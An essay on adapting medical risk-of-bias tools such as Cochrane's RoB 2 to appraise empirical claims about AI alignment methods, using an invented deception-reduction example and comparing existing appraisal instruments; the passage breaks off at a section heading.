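# Risk-of-bias domains for judging empirical claims about AI alignment methods

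## What risk of bias means and what is being appraised

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design, conduct or reporting systematically shifted its result. The term comes from medicine, where reviewers who pool clinical trials have to decide how far to trust each trial's numbers. For randomised trials, they mostly use a tool from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews.

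Alignment researchers make similar claims. An alignment method is a technique meant to make a model behave as intended, or to detect when it does not. A typical paper reports that a method made an unwanted behaviour rarer or easier to catch. There appears to be no agreed tool yet for judging the bias in such a result. The closest is probably the code that Navaie (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie scores a whole paper 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles, including transparency and full reporting. The scores measure how open the work is to checking, but not whether a particular number in it is too high.

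### Bias and what people confuse it with

Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. For an alignment method, the yardstick becomes a very large and flawless run of the same comparison. In symbols:

reported effect = true effect + bias + random error

Readers can see only the measured result, not the error in it. Suppose a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) overlooks deception in politely hedged answers, and a training method happens to teach the scored model to hedge. The measured rate of deception will then fall more than the real rate. Repeating the test on ten thousand prompts would not reduce this error.

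Random error is different from bias. Tests on three sets of 200 prompts might show drops of 8, 3 and 12 percentage points purely because the prompts differ. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) explains that if the same study were repeated many times, bias would make the results wrong on average, whereas random error would scatter them around the right answer. More data reduces the scatter, but it also narrows the confidence interval around a biased figure, which makes the figure look more trustworthy than it is.

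Poor reporting is a third issue. If a paper doesn't say how much the competing method was tuned, the assessor can't tell whether that method had a fair chance. The assessor then answers "no information", which describes the reporting and does not show bias. Contacting the researchers is of limited help. In a survey of 104 trialists cited by Higgins and colleagues, 43% said, when asked directly, that the data analysts in their double-blind trials did not know who had received which treatment, but only 3% of the corresponding articles reported this. The recommended approach is to ask an open question ("describe what you did") rather than one that invites a yes.

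Applicability is whether an unbiased result answers the reader's question. A careful test might establish that a method reduces deception in a small chat model answering single questions in English. Someone deploying a large coding agent for days at a time would learn rather little from it, even though the test was sound. Appraisers can record both risk of bias and applicability as long as they keep the two judgements separate. The NIH Library lists QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests, as covering both.

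"Quality" is too broad a term for what is being appraised here. Sterne and colleagues explain that Cochrane dropped it because it includes features, such as calculating the sample size in advance, that have no inherent link to bias. A trial of surgery may follow the best possible practice and still be biased because nobody could hide the operation from the patient. Good documentation of an AI evaluation doesn't rule out bias either. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), for instance, provides a documentation template with a category for contamination risks, threats to validity and sources of variance. Contamination means that test items, or close copies, appear in a model's training data. A completed template makes an assessor's work much easier, but researchers can fully document a badly biased test.

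### How RoB 2 works

RoB 2 is the 2019 revision of a tool that Cochrane introduced in 2008. It has five domains, each a distinct route by which bias can enter a result, and the assessor judges each domain separately. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, set out the issues in each:

| Domain | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Whether chance alone decided who got which treatment, whether staff could foresee the next allocation, and whether differences between the groups at the start suggest a fault |
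| Deviations from intended interventions | Whether participants and carers knew the treatment, whether the trial itself pushed people off the planned course, and whether the analysis was appropriate |
| Missing outcome data | Whether nearly everyone has a recorded outcome and, if not, whether the gaps probably depend on what the outcome was |
| Measurement of the outcome | Whether the measure was suitable and the same in both groups, and whether knowledge of the treatment probably swayed the people scoring it |
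| Selection of the reported result | Whether the analysis followed a plan fixed before anyone saw unblinded outcomes, and whether the trialists picked the number from several they had computed |

The developers chose the five domains on empirical and theoretical grounds. All are compulsory, and assessors may not add a sixth. But the list applies to only one kind of study. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) adds a domain for trials that randomise whole clusters, such as clinics or schools, to cover how individuals within each cluster came to take part.

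Within each domain, the assessor answers signalling questions, which are mostly factual and inform the judgement. One example is "Were participants aware of their assigned intervention during the trial?" Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, count 22 such questions, three to seven per domain, and say the work takes half an hour or more for each trial report. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. "Yes" and "probably yes" affect the judgement in the same way, but "yes" usually means the evidence is firm, while "probably yes" usually means the assessor inferred the answer. Some questions apply only after a particular answer to an earlier one, and the assessor otherwise marks them "not applicable".

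An assessor should answer "no information" only when the report omits the details and a guess would be unreasonable. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator and the report doesn't say how staff concealed the allocation, "probably yes, they concealed it" may be a fair answer. Few settings in alignment research are as tightly regulated, so assessors can probably make such generous guesses less often. The effect of answering "no information" depends on the question. It counts as no sign of a problem when the question is about signs of a problem, but it is a reason for concern when the question is about something any competent report would include, such as how many participants dropped out.

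An algorithm then uses the answers to propose a judgement for the domain: low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk of bias. The assessor can override the proposal but has to write down why. Concern is appropriate only where the bias is likely to be large enough to matter for the conclusion. The assessor may also note the probable direction of the bias, but should leave this blank rather than guess. The overall rating is generally the same as that of the worst-rated domain.

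Applying the tool still takes judgment. Cochrane requires at least two people to do it independently, with good reason. In a study by Chintalapati and colleagues, two annotators answered the same 440 questions on 20 trial reports, both with help from a language model. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. A new tool for alignment claims, with less settled questions, would probably not produce better agreement at first.

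The most important feature of RoB 2 for alignment papers is that an assessor judges a single result, never the trial as a whole. If the doctors scoring a trial's outcomes knew who had received the drug, their knowledge can hardly alter a count of deaths, but it can easily bias a rating of pain, so the two results deserve different judgements although they come from the same patients. An alignment paper might likewise report that a method lowers deception, as scored by a judge model, and leaves accuracy on a multiple-choice exam unchanged, as scored by an answer key. A fault in the judge model would affect only the first result. Research on AI tools, if not on alignment, already follows this practice. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pools studies of programmers, applies RoB 2 to its randomised studies and gives each pairing of study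 and result its own row.

### The claims that alignment papers make

The result being appraised is a single comparison of a method with an alternative, called the baseline, on one outcome. Three kinds of comparison account for much of the empirical work.

Many papers claim that a training method reduces a bad behaviour. To test this, the researchers train one copy of a model with the method and another without it (or with an older method), give both the same prompts, and compare how often each shows the behaviour. This design is the most similar to a drug trial, although the researchers can start with identical copies, which is impossible with patients.

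A detector does not change the model. It may be a second model that reads transcripts, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The outcome is accuracy, measured as the share of bad responses the detector flags at a given rate of false alarms. Someone must first label which responses are bad, and the result cannot be more reliable than those labels. The medical counterpart is a study of a diagnostic test, which RoB 2 was not designed to assess.

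Other researchers intervene inside the model while it runs, typically by adding a fixed vector to its activations to steer it, for example, towards honesty or away from flattery. They can adjust the strength of the steering, and strong enough steering may suppress almost any behaviour by ruining the model's answers altogether. A claim about steering therefore means little without the strength used and some measure of what else changed.

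All of these claims are about a difference. Navaie argues that alignment research ultimately needs evidence that a catastrophic failure will not happen at all, which is harder to establish, and that a good average can conceal a few severe failures. Even an unbiased comparison would not provide that evidence. If a model gives no bad responses to 200 prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate for prompts of the same kind is still about 1.5%.

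### Writing the claim down

Before answering any signalling question, the assessor specifies the claim. Sterne and colleagues have the assessor name the two interventions, the outcome and the exact number under assessment, or the table or paragraph that reports it, and then list the documents consulted. For an alignment claim, the assessor also needs to record the model and the prompts, because either could have been chosen to make the method look better. In a trial, the patients are both treated and measured, but in a test of a language model, the method acts on the model while the measurement depends on the prompts.

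The invented example below will serve for the whole appraisal. A paper announces that "method M reduces deception". Written out, the claim is a good deal narrower:

| Entry | What to record | Method M |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact model and version | One open-weight chat model, in one version |
| Method | What the researchers did, with settings and number of runs | Additional fine-tuning; one training run |
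| Baseline | The alternative, and the effort spent on it | The same model without the fine-tuning |
| Outcome | The behaviour, and who or what scores it | Share of responses that a judge model labels deceptive |
| Test set | Number and origin of the items, and whether they were held out | 200 prompts; origin not stated |
| Size of effect | Counts, difference and interval | From 40 of 200 (20%) to 24 of 200 (12%), a drop of 8 points |

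The test set consists of the items on which the researchers computed the reported result. It counts as held out if no choice about the method depended on those items, but the researchers don't report whether this was true for M. M's builders (the people who devised the method and gain if it works) were also its evaluators (the people who choose, run or score the test). They used a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run. They don't report how many versions of M they tried or whether they checked for contamination. They also don't describe their elicitation effort, which is the work put into bringing out the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If nobody tried hard to make the fine-tuned model deceive, 12% may be only the rate at which it deceives unprompted.

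The entry for the method should also state which training runs count. RoB 2 separates the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect of adhering to it, and a roughly similar distinction applies to training. If three of ten runs collapse and the builders report the average of the other seven, their figure describes how M performs when training succeeds. Someone deciding whether to adopt M would want the average over all ten.

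The same drop can also sound larger or smaller depending on whether it is reported as 8 percentage points, a relative reduction of 40%, or 16 responses out of 200. Percentage points suit an appraisal best, since an assessor can add and subtract them, and on this test one point is two responses.

Random error alone makes the figure imprecise. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 1 to 15 points if the two sets of responses were independent, but both models answered the same prompts, so the interval depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. If b is the number of prompts on which only the baseline deceived, and c is the number on which only the fine-tuned model did, the effect is (b − c)/200 and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/200)/200. With b = 16 and c = 0, the interval is about 4 to 12 points. With b = 40 and c = 24, it runs from just above zero to 16 points.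 Both cases give the same two percentages, so an assessor should ask for the prompt-by-prompt results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends preserving this pairing when comparing models and stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. M's interval covers the choice of prompts but not possible variation between training runs.

Bias adds to that, and even a small bias can matter. If the judge model misses four more deceptive answers from the fine-tuned model than from the baseline, that error accounts for 2 of the 8 points. A net error of 16 answers, out of the 400 scored, would account for the whole effect.

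## Deciding which candidates deserve to be domains

The measured 8-point drop in deception could be too large for reasons other than a judge model that favours method M. M's builders may have tried many versions and kept whichever did best on the 200 prompts. They may have compared M with an untuned model, or tested five kinds of deception and reported only one. An assessor could extend this list almost indefinitely, but a tool that covered all of it would take days to apply.

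Seven candidates seem worth considering: evaluators who are not independent of the builders, tuning on the test set, picking favourable seeds or prompts, weak baselines, low elicitation effort, contamination, and selective reporting of tasks. Their apparent importance isn't enough to make each one a domain.

### Five tests for a candidate

A candidate should pass five tests:

- Mechanism: there is a causal explanation of how the fault changes a result, and it predicts the direction.
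- Evidence: results with the fault differ, on average, from results without it.
- Judgeability: an assessor can usually tell from the paper, code and data whether the fault occurred.
- Distinctness: the fault can occur without the faults that other domains cover.
- Discrimination: some studies do well on it and others do badly.

The mechanism and evidence tests roughly match the theoretical and empirical grounds on which the developers of RoB 2 chose its domains. A candidate can pass one test and fail the other. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how the features of medical trials relate to their results. In four of five analyses, trials published in languages other than English reported larger effects. But language can't itself inflate a measurement. The pattern appeared only in certain groups of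 trials, such as those of complementary medicine, where Wang and colleagues suspect methodological flaws are more common. Judging trials by language would therefore penalise sound ones published in Chinese without detecting flaws in those published in English.

It matters whether an assessor can judge a candidate domain, because some serious faults leave no trace in the paper. For example, builders may discard a test result because they dislike it. An assessor can at best ask about a safeguard against this, such as a dated plan that the builders published before the test.

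If domains aren't distinct, an assessor counts the same fault twice. This double counting does less harm in RoB 2, where the overall rating generally follows the worst domain, than it would in a scheme that adds up scores. Even so, overlapping domains take extra time to assess and make a paper with one problem look as if it has two.

Discrimination is the least strict of the five tests, because assessors judge bias rather than rank studies. If every study has the same fault, the assessor should record it for all of them. But a domain on which every study gets the same answer won't help a reader choose between two methods, and its threshold may be far too high or too low.

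### How medicine gathered its evidence

Medical researchers have spent decades testing whether particular safeguards change trial results. They start from meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of the same treatment. Within each one, they compare the average effect in trials that had a safeguard with the average effect in trials that didn't, then combine these differences across many meta-analyses. If unblinded trials of a painkiller show a bigger benefit than blinded trials of it, the drug itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

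For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio without the safeguard ÷ odds ratio with the safeguard

In the example of method M, the fine-tuned model gave 24 deceptive responses and 176 others, so its odds of deception were 24/176, or about 0.14. The baseline's odds were 40/160, or 0.25. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.55. If careful tests of M gave an average odds ratio of 0.68 and careless ones gave 0.55, dividing the careless figure by the careful one would give about 0.8. A value below 1 means that the careless tests exaggerated the benefit.

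Wang and colleagues counted how often such comparisons pointed towards exaggeration. Their counts for yes-or-no outcomes were as follows:

| Feature of the trials | Analyses | Larger effects | Significantly larger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or unclear allocation concealment | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Poor or unclear random sequence | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Poor or unclear double blinding | 15 | 10 | 5 |
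| Smaller sample | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Allocation concealment means that the staff who enrol patients can't find out which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor might steer healthier patients towards the new drug. It sounds like a minor administrative detail, yet it has a more consistent record than double blinding, which most people would probably think of first. (Double blinding here means that at least two of three groups, namely patients, staff and outcome assessors, didn't know who had received which treatment.)

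These counts are crude. A small analysis can miss a real difference, and many of the 80 studies may share trials, which is why Wang and colleagues didn't pool them. For continuous outcomes, only one of six analyses found a significant link with allocation concealment. The comparisons also group trials with unclear reporting with those that have a known fault, so they can't show whether poor reporting alone predicts exaggerated results. Knowing that would help in judging alignment papers, where "no information" is likely to be a common answer.

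The type of outcome made a large difference. Poor or unclear allocation concealment was associated with significantly larger effects in five of six analyses of subjective outcomes, but in only one of ten analyses of objective outcomes. For double blinding, the figures were four of five for subjective outcomes and two of eight for objective ones. This supports RoB 2's practice of judging each result separately.

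The effects of candidate domains can also be hard to separate. Concealment protects the way patients enter the groups, so in theory it should matter equally for subjective and objective outcomes. Wang and colleagues suspect that trials with poor concealment often lacked blinding too, and that some of the apparent effect of one flaw is really the effect of the other. Alignment research will probably have the same difficulty, since a team that tunes its baseline carelessly may well be careless about contamination.

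### What the evidence on blinding implies

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found 47 such studies that dealt with blinding, and pooled results instead of counting studies. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.82 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.96) when outcome assessors knew who had received the treatment, based on 1,579 trials in 119 meta-analyses. It was 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) when patients and healthcare providers knew. That interval includes 1, so there may have been no exaggeration in those trials.

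Pitre and colleagues had low certainty in both estimates, partly because nearly all of the studies were at high risk of bias. Few studies adjusted for differences in allocation concealment. Among those that did adjust, the estimate for patients and providers moved closer to 1, at 0.94. Only one study gave an adjusted estimate for outcome assessors, which was 1.04 (interval 0.88 to 1.22).

Comparisons within a single trial are more convincing because blinded and unblinded assessors can score the same outcomes. Three such studies, covering 83 trials, gave a pooled ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). Pitre and colleagues had moderate certainty in this figure. If M's scoring exaggerated the benefit to the same degree, the odds ratio should have been about 0.63 instead of 0.55, and the drop in deception roughly 6.3 points instead of 8. Nobody has shown that the medical figure applies to language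 models, but it gives an idea of the scale of the possible bias.

MetaBLIND (Moustgaard et al., 2020) did not find a difference in results between trials with and without blinding. Pitre and colleagues describe its estimates as imprecise and compatible with either over- or underestimation. They also credit it for RoB 2's more nuanced treatment of blinding, but RoB 2 came out a year earlier, so any influence must predate MetaBLIND's publication.

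Researchers had treated blinding as an important safeguard for decades, but MetaBLIND, a large study, didn't confirm that it changes results on average. Its estimates were too imprecise to show that blinding is unnecessary, and comparisons within trials suggest that it does matter. Widely accepted domains need testing as much as unfamiliar ones do. In alignment research, people are probably most likely to accept contamination and evaluator independence as domains without much evidence.

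There is some disagreement about what an assessor should do in the meantime. An assessor could ask whether the fault could plausibly have affected this particular outcome, and raise a concern only if so. Pitre and colleagues suggest that assessors may need to rate unblinded trials as high risk almost always, because nobody can yet tell confidently when blinding matters. That is defensible where many trials use blinding, but it would be less helpful in alignment research, where some safeguards are so rare that nearly every paper would get the same rating. Asking about the particular outcome seems better, provided the assessor writes down the reasoning.

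Some of RoB 2's own domains have little evidence of this kind to support them. Wang and colleagues found that the few analyses of missing outcome data differed even in the direction of the effect, as did those of selective outcome reporting. None of the 80 studies examined what happens when trialists choose a result from several measures or analyses. The case for including that domain is therefore mainly theoretical, but the theory is strong, because anyone who picks the best of ten noisy results will overstate the effect on average. Developers of a new tool can reasonably include a domain on strong theoretical grounds, as long as they treat it as provisional and go on to test it.

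Comparing trials also requires enough trials in each group. Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, wanted to know whether blinding the data analyst made a difference in studies of oral health, but too few trials had blinded the analyst. Alignment research would have the same problem with several candidate domains. In a pilot by Navaie, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its main claim, so there was no checked group to compare with the rest.

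Alignment researchers can make comparisons within a study more easily than doctors, who can't observe a patient going through the same illness twice. Evaluators can give the same 400 responses to a judge that knows which model wrote each one and to a judge that doesn't. They can also rerun a comparison after tuning the baseline as carefully as the method. These comparisons require some computing and access to the models and prompts, but researchers could start them well before the field has produced enough careful papers to compare with careless ones.

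### The nearest existing instruments

The existing tool that most resembles RoB 2 for machine learning is probably SRB-6, which Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, devised for studies comparing language models with specialised models. Rezaee argues that clinical tools assume a treatment-effect design and so don't transfer to comparisons of learning systems. The clinical questions clearly need replacing, but SRB-6 keeps RoB 2's basic structure. Rezaee applied it to 43 studies:

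| SRB-6 domain | Question | Low risk | High risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | Did the study include a matched and tuned specialised model? | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| Information parity | Did both sides have equal access to relevant information? | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Budget parity | Did the researchers match the compute, parameters or data, or at least report them? | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| Contamination control | Did anyone address overlap between the test set and the training data? | 4 | 1 | 38 |
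| Construct validity | Does the metric test the property claimed, as opposed to accuracy alone? | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Evaluative independence | Did anyone other than the method's proposers produce the evidence? | 26 | 17 | 0 |

Of the 258 ratings, 32% were low risk, 13% high risk and 55% unclear. Rezaee made all of them alone, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. An "unclear" rating means only that Rezaee couldn't settle the question from the sources read for the review.

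Evaluative independence is the only domain with no unclear ratings, and it accounts for half of the high ones. Without it, two thirds of the ratings would be unclear. It is evidently easy to judge, but its criterion describes the literature on a system rather than the result under appraisal. A study is at high risk if only the system's builders have ever evaluated the system. A second team's evaluation may be valuable, but it can't remove bias from the number the builders originally reported.

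The criterion for contamination has a similar problem. Rezaee gives a high rating only when a later audit found contamination that the original study missed, so a study that nobody audits can't be rated high risk. This may be why there is only one high rating among the 43.

Only three studies had low risk ratings in four or more domains and no high ratings, and all three were either ablations (experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributes) or independent re-analyses. One of them, by Tan and colleagues, removed the language model from three forecasting systems, which then performed as well or better. Rezaee takes this as a sign that evidence survives scrutiny when it was designed to be scrutinised. That may be true, but the domains partly guarantee the result, because any system tested only by its own authors automatically got a high rating and so couldn't be in this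 group. Rezaee also chose some of the domains because the evidence in the review had shown them to matter, and then applied them to the same evidence, so the ratings can't independently confirm that the domains were well chosen.

Navaie reports two small exercises with ECAISA, a rubric for alignment papers. In the pilot, Navaie alone coded ten papers for five yes-or-no markers. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial tests, one met the transparency standard, one met the complete-reporting standard, and nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk. None cited independent verification, but with only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion that do so extends to about 28%.

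The other exercise used the full rubric to audit eight influential papers. A second coder scored three of them, which gave 24 scores to compare. The two coders agreed on 83% of these, and their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.79. That kappa looks far better than the 0.40 that Chintalapati and colleagues found for RoB 2, but Navaie acknowledges that the overlap was small and the uncertainty wide.

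All eight papers scored 0 for full reporting and 0 for uncertainty accounting, while the average for evidence-proportional claims was exactly 1 in every group of papers. Two coders can agree closely on such scores by learning that one principle nearly always gets 0 and another nearly always gets 1, so their agreement is weak evidence that they can tell a good paper from a bad one.

The results on uncertainty depend heavily on the threshold. In the pilot, a proper limitations section was enough, and nine of ten papers passed. In the audit, none of the eight papers scored above 0, because the rubric requires structured records such as a register of known unknowns. Neither version would pass the discrimination test.

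Navaie's text and table are also inconsistent on independent verification, which is scored out of 2. The text describes the scores as "near zero" in every group. In the table, the mean is 0 for papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but 0.75 for papers on learning from human feedback and 1.00 for each of the other two groups. The average across all eight papers is about 0.6.

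The codebook explains some of the difference. A paper can score 1 for strong internal verification even if nobody outside the team has checked anything. The group means imply that at most one of the eight papers scored 2, so Navaie is probably right that outside checks were rare. But a score for independent verification shouldn't go up because the authors checked their own work. An alignment tool would do better to assess internal and external checks separately. It should also avoid ECAISA's rule of giving the lower score whenever evidence is missing, since this makes poor reporting look the same as poor practice.

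PROBAST+AI is a tool for appraising medical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. It has one part for how researchers developed a model and another for how they evaluated it. Both parts cover the same four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The tool has 34 signalling questions in total, plus six separate items on applicability.

*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (Yimer, Belsti and colleagues, 2026) applied PROBAST+AI to 20 models that predict which women will develop type 2 diabetes after having diabetes in pregnancy. It generally found a low risk of bias, but had high concerns about applicability for 60% of the models. The low ratings are a little surprising, since only one of the 19 studies justified its sample size and many didn't report how they dealt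 with missing data. Assessors evidently still have to use judgement, even with a long list of questions to guide them.

PROBAST+AI separates development from evaluation, which would be useful for alignment methods because a method's builders could train a model carefully and then test it badly. But PROBAST+AI is for judging how well a model predicts, not how a method compares with its alternative, so it has no obvious place for baseline strength.

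### Where construct validity belongs

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what its name suggests. For M, it depends on whether responses that a judge model labels deceptive really are deceptive. SRB-6 treats construct validity as a domain of bias, but it fits better under applicability.

Suppose the judge model counts every false statement as deception, including honest mistakes. The share of responses labeled deceptive may still have fallen by exactly 8 points, and a very large, flawless repeat of the test would find the same drop. The result is then unbiased, but it is about false statements rather than deception. It is useful to a reader who wants fewer false statements but not to one worried about deliberate deceit. The risk of bias should be the same for both readers, so this problem of construct validity belongs under applicability, which can differ between them. Construct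 validity also does poorly on the mechanism test, because measuring the wrong thing might make a method look better or worse.

The case against this choice is fairly strong. If a paper claims that M "reduces deception", an assessor who moves the problem to applicability could give a low-risk rating to a claim nobody has tested. Many readers will read only the rating. Anyone who looked only at the bias ratings in Yimer and colleagues' review would have missed the main weakness of most of the models. Construct validity can also distinguish between studies, as Rezaee rated 15 as low risk and four as high. RoB 2 also includes the suitability of the outcome measure in one of its domains.

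A poor measure sometimes produces bias too, as with the judge model that misses deception in hedged answers. A reasonable rule is to treat a measurement problem as bias when it affects the two models differently, and as an applicability problem when it affects both equally. None of the seven candidates is specifically about measurement, so unequal scoring errors have to go under evaluator independence. The fit is imperfect, but that candidate already covers who or what scored the test. Because some readers will look only at the bias rating, the assessor should also state the outcome exactly as the researchers measured it, for example as "responses that the judge model labelled deceptive".

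### The seven candidates compared

The distinctness test reduces the seven candidates to six domains. Tuning on the test set and picking seeds or prompts both involve looking at results and then making a choice that favours the method. In both cases the assessor needs to know how many options the builders tried and which items they used to compare them, so it makes sense to judge the two together. Selective task reporting is similar but separate, because every figure in the paper may be correct even though tasks with less flattering results were left out.

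Evaluator independence is also hard to separate from other domains, because a builder's interest in the outcome can affect a result only through something else, such as a weak baseline or a generous scoring rule. Medical evidence gives the domain little support either. For yes-or-no outcomes, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between effect size and industry funding in three analyses, or between effect size and competing interests in two, though these are too few to settle the matter. The best argument for keeping independence as a domain is that assessors can usually judge it, while many of the choices that a builder's interest could influence leave no record.

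It is hard to tell in which direction weak elicitation and contamination bias a comparison. If evaluators make too little effort to bring out deception in either model, they may understate M's benefit, because they see less deception for M to remove. They will overstate it if M merely makes deception harder to bring out. Contamination may largely cancel out when both models learned from the same data, but it will favour M if the test prompts appeared only in M's fine-tuning data. The assessor therefore has to ask how each fault affected each model.

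The table sets the candidates against the three instruments. For PROBAST+AI, it gives the domain with the closest subject.

| Candidate | SRB-6 | ECAISA | PROBAST+AI | Hardest test to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator independence | Evaluative independence | Independent verification; disclosure of conflicts | None | Distinctness, because it works through other faults |
| Test-set tuning | None | Partly, through plans fixed in advance | Analysis | Judgeability, because failed attempts may leave no record |
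| Seed and prompt selection | None | Partly, through robustness checks | Analysis | Distinctness from test-set tuning; merge the two |
| Baseline strength | Baseline adequacy; budget parity | Partly, through clear baselines | None | Judgeability, since SRB-6 found budget parity unclear in 37 of 43 studies |
| Elicitation effort | None | Red-teaming | None | Mechanism, because the direction depends on the method |
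| Contamination | Contamination control | None | Participants and data sources | Judgeability, since SRB-6 found it unclear in 38 of 43 studies |
| Selective task reporting | None | Full reporting | Analysis | Discrimination, since all eight papers in ECAISA's audit scored 0 for full reporting |

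## Checking whether the evaluators were independent of the builders

Method M's builders also tested it, which seems to be normal in alignment research, since no paper in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check. But evaluators can lack independence in several ways, which affect a result differently. For example, builders who write the test prompts can favour their method in ways that builders who run somebody else's test can't. An assessor should therefore ask separately who chose the test, who ran it, who scored it, and who could have stopped publication.

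### The signalling questions

| Task | Signalling question | Example of a low-risk answer | Example of a high-risk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Did someone with no stake in the method choose the prompts and the outcome? | Yes: a second team wrote the 200 prompts after the builders had frozen M | No: the builders wrote the prompts while they were still adjusting M |
| Running the test | Did the evaluators give both models the same care and the same number of attempts? | Yes: an outside team ran both models once, with one script | No: the builders looked for bugs and reran M after a poor result, but ran the baseline once |
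| Scoring the responses | Could the scorer tell which responses came from the method? | No: graders saw shuffled responses without model names | Yes: the judge model's instructions described one set as coming from "the safety-trained model" |
| Publishing the result | Could the builders or their employer have blocked or changed an unfavourable report? | No: the evaluators had a written right to publish | Yes: the laboratory had to approve the text |

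These questions are about control and safeguards, so the author list is not always enough to answer them. Builders who score shuffled, unlabelled responses may pose a lower risk of bias than outside graders who know which model wrote each response.

A veto over publication affects which numbers readers see, even though it can't change a number the evaluators have already computed. If a laboratory commissions three tests of M and releases only the most favourable, the published report may be accurate in every detail and still exaggerate what M does.

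### Why builders tend to win their own comparisons

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) explains how honest researchers can end up favouring their own method. They know its settings better than anyone and may set a competitor's badly without realising. If their own method does poorly, they search stubbornly for a programming error, but they tend to accept a poor result from a competitor. A team that looks for bugs only after bad results will fix the errors that hurt its method but not those that help it. Researchers also keep adjusting their method during development, often on the same data they later use to show that it works.

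Builders also have an incentive to get favorable results. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, a 2018 white paper, points out that anyone proposing a new method in practice has to show that it beats its competitors in at least some situations, since otherwise the method has little reason to exist.

Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed articles on classification methods in seven journals from 2010 to 2012. Of the 55 that compared methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. Similar numbers of the 43 claimed general superiority, a more limited advantage, or comparable performance. The other 12 articles only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

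The absence of failures may also result more from what gets published in journals than from how any one test was run. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams trying the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one gets it by tuning the method. The lucky team has done nothing wrong, and an assessor could examine its paper closely without finding a fault.

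Boulesteix and colleagues therefore want more neutral comparison studies, which meet three conditions:

- The article is mainly about the comparison and doesn't aim to introduce a new method.
- The researchers are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is probably less neutral than someone who has often used several of them in consulting work.
- The researchers choose the methods, data sets and evaluation criteria in a rational way.

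By this standard, a comparison in a paper by a method's builders illustrates that the method is promising. That seems a sensible way to read most papers that introduce alignment methods.

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021), Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues measured the difference for methods that clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair of methods, they compared the result in the paper that introduced the newer one with results from later papers by researchers who had developed neither. Using the same pairs in both groups matters because newer methods should be better on average if the field is making progress.

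The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it, but only 64% of 77 later comparisons. When Buchka and colleagues counted each experiment within a paper separately, the figures were 83% and 61%. The newer methods were often better, but less reliably than their builders' papers suggested.

These percentages reflect the number of wins but not their size, so they can't be used to correct M's 8 points. The person extracting the data also knew which papers were neutral and expected them to be less favourable. Some of the fall would probably have happened even if every builder had been fair, since a method that was lucky in its first test is more likely to get published and unlikely to be as lucky again.

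Another experiment suggests that a builder's interest isn't the whole explanation. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method on the study design that the other's developers had used. Three of the four methods did worse than in their own developers' design. One of them, SFMEB, ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its own developers' design, but below every competitor in 17 of 24 settings in the other team's.

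The change of data sets was the main cause of the gaps. Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the developers had rigged their tests, and they suggest that differences in expertise and field of application may also explain such gaps. They found an error in the SFMEB paper's accuracy calculation that had made competing methods look more accurate. NEMO was the one method that held up well. Its developers had used a design from an earlier benchmark, so they had less room to fit the test to the method.

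If outsiders find that an alignment method has a smaller effect than its builders reported, the builders' test may have been biased, or the outsiders may have tested something different. For example, a method might reduce deception in short chats but not in long coding tasks. Outsiders who test it on coding will then find a smaller effect even if the original result was sound, which is a problem of applicability rather than bias. To check for bias, outsiders need to repeat the original comparison on new prompts of the same kind before testing other uses.

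Neutral researchers also have plenty of freedom in designing a test. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the data sets, the performance measure and how the researchers combined the results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) acknowledges that readers can't fully verify neutrality. An outside evaluator has less reason to choose the design that favors M, but could still choose it by accident.

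### Whether the scorer knew which model was which

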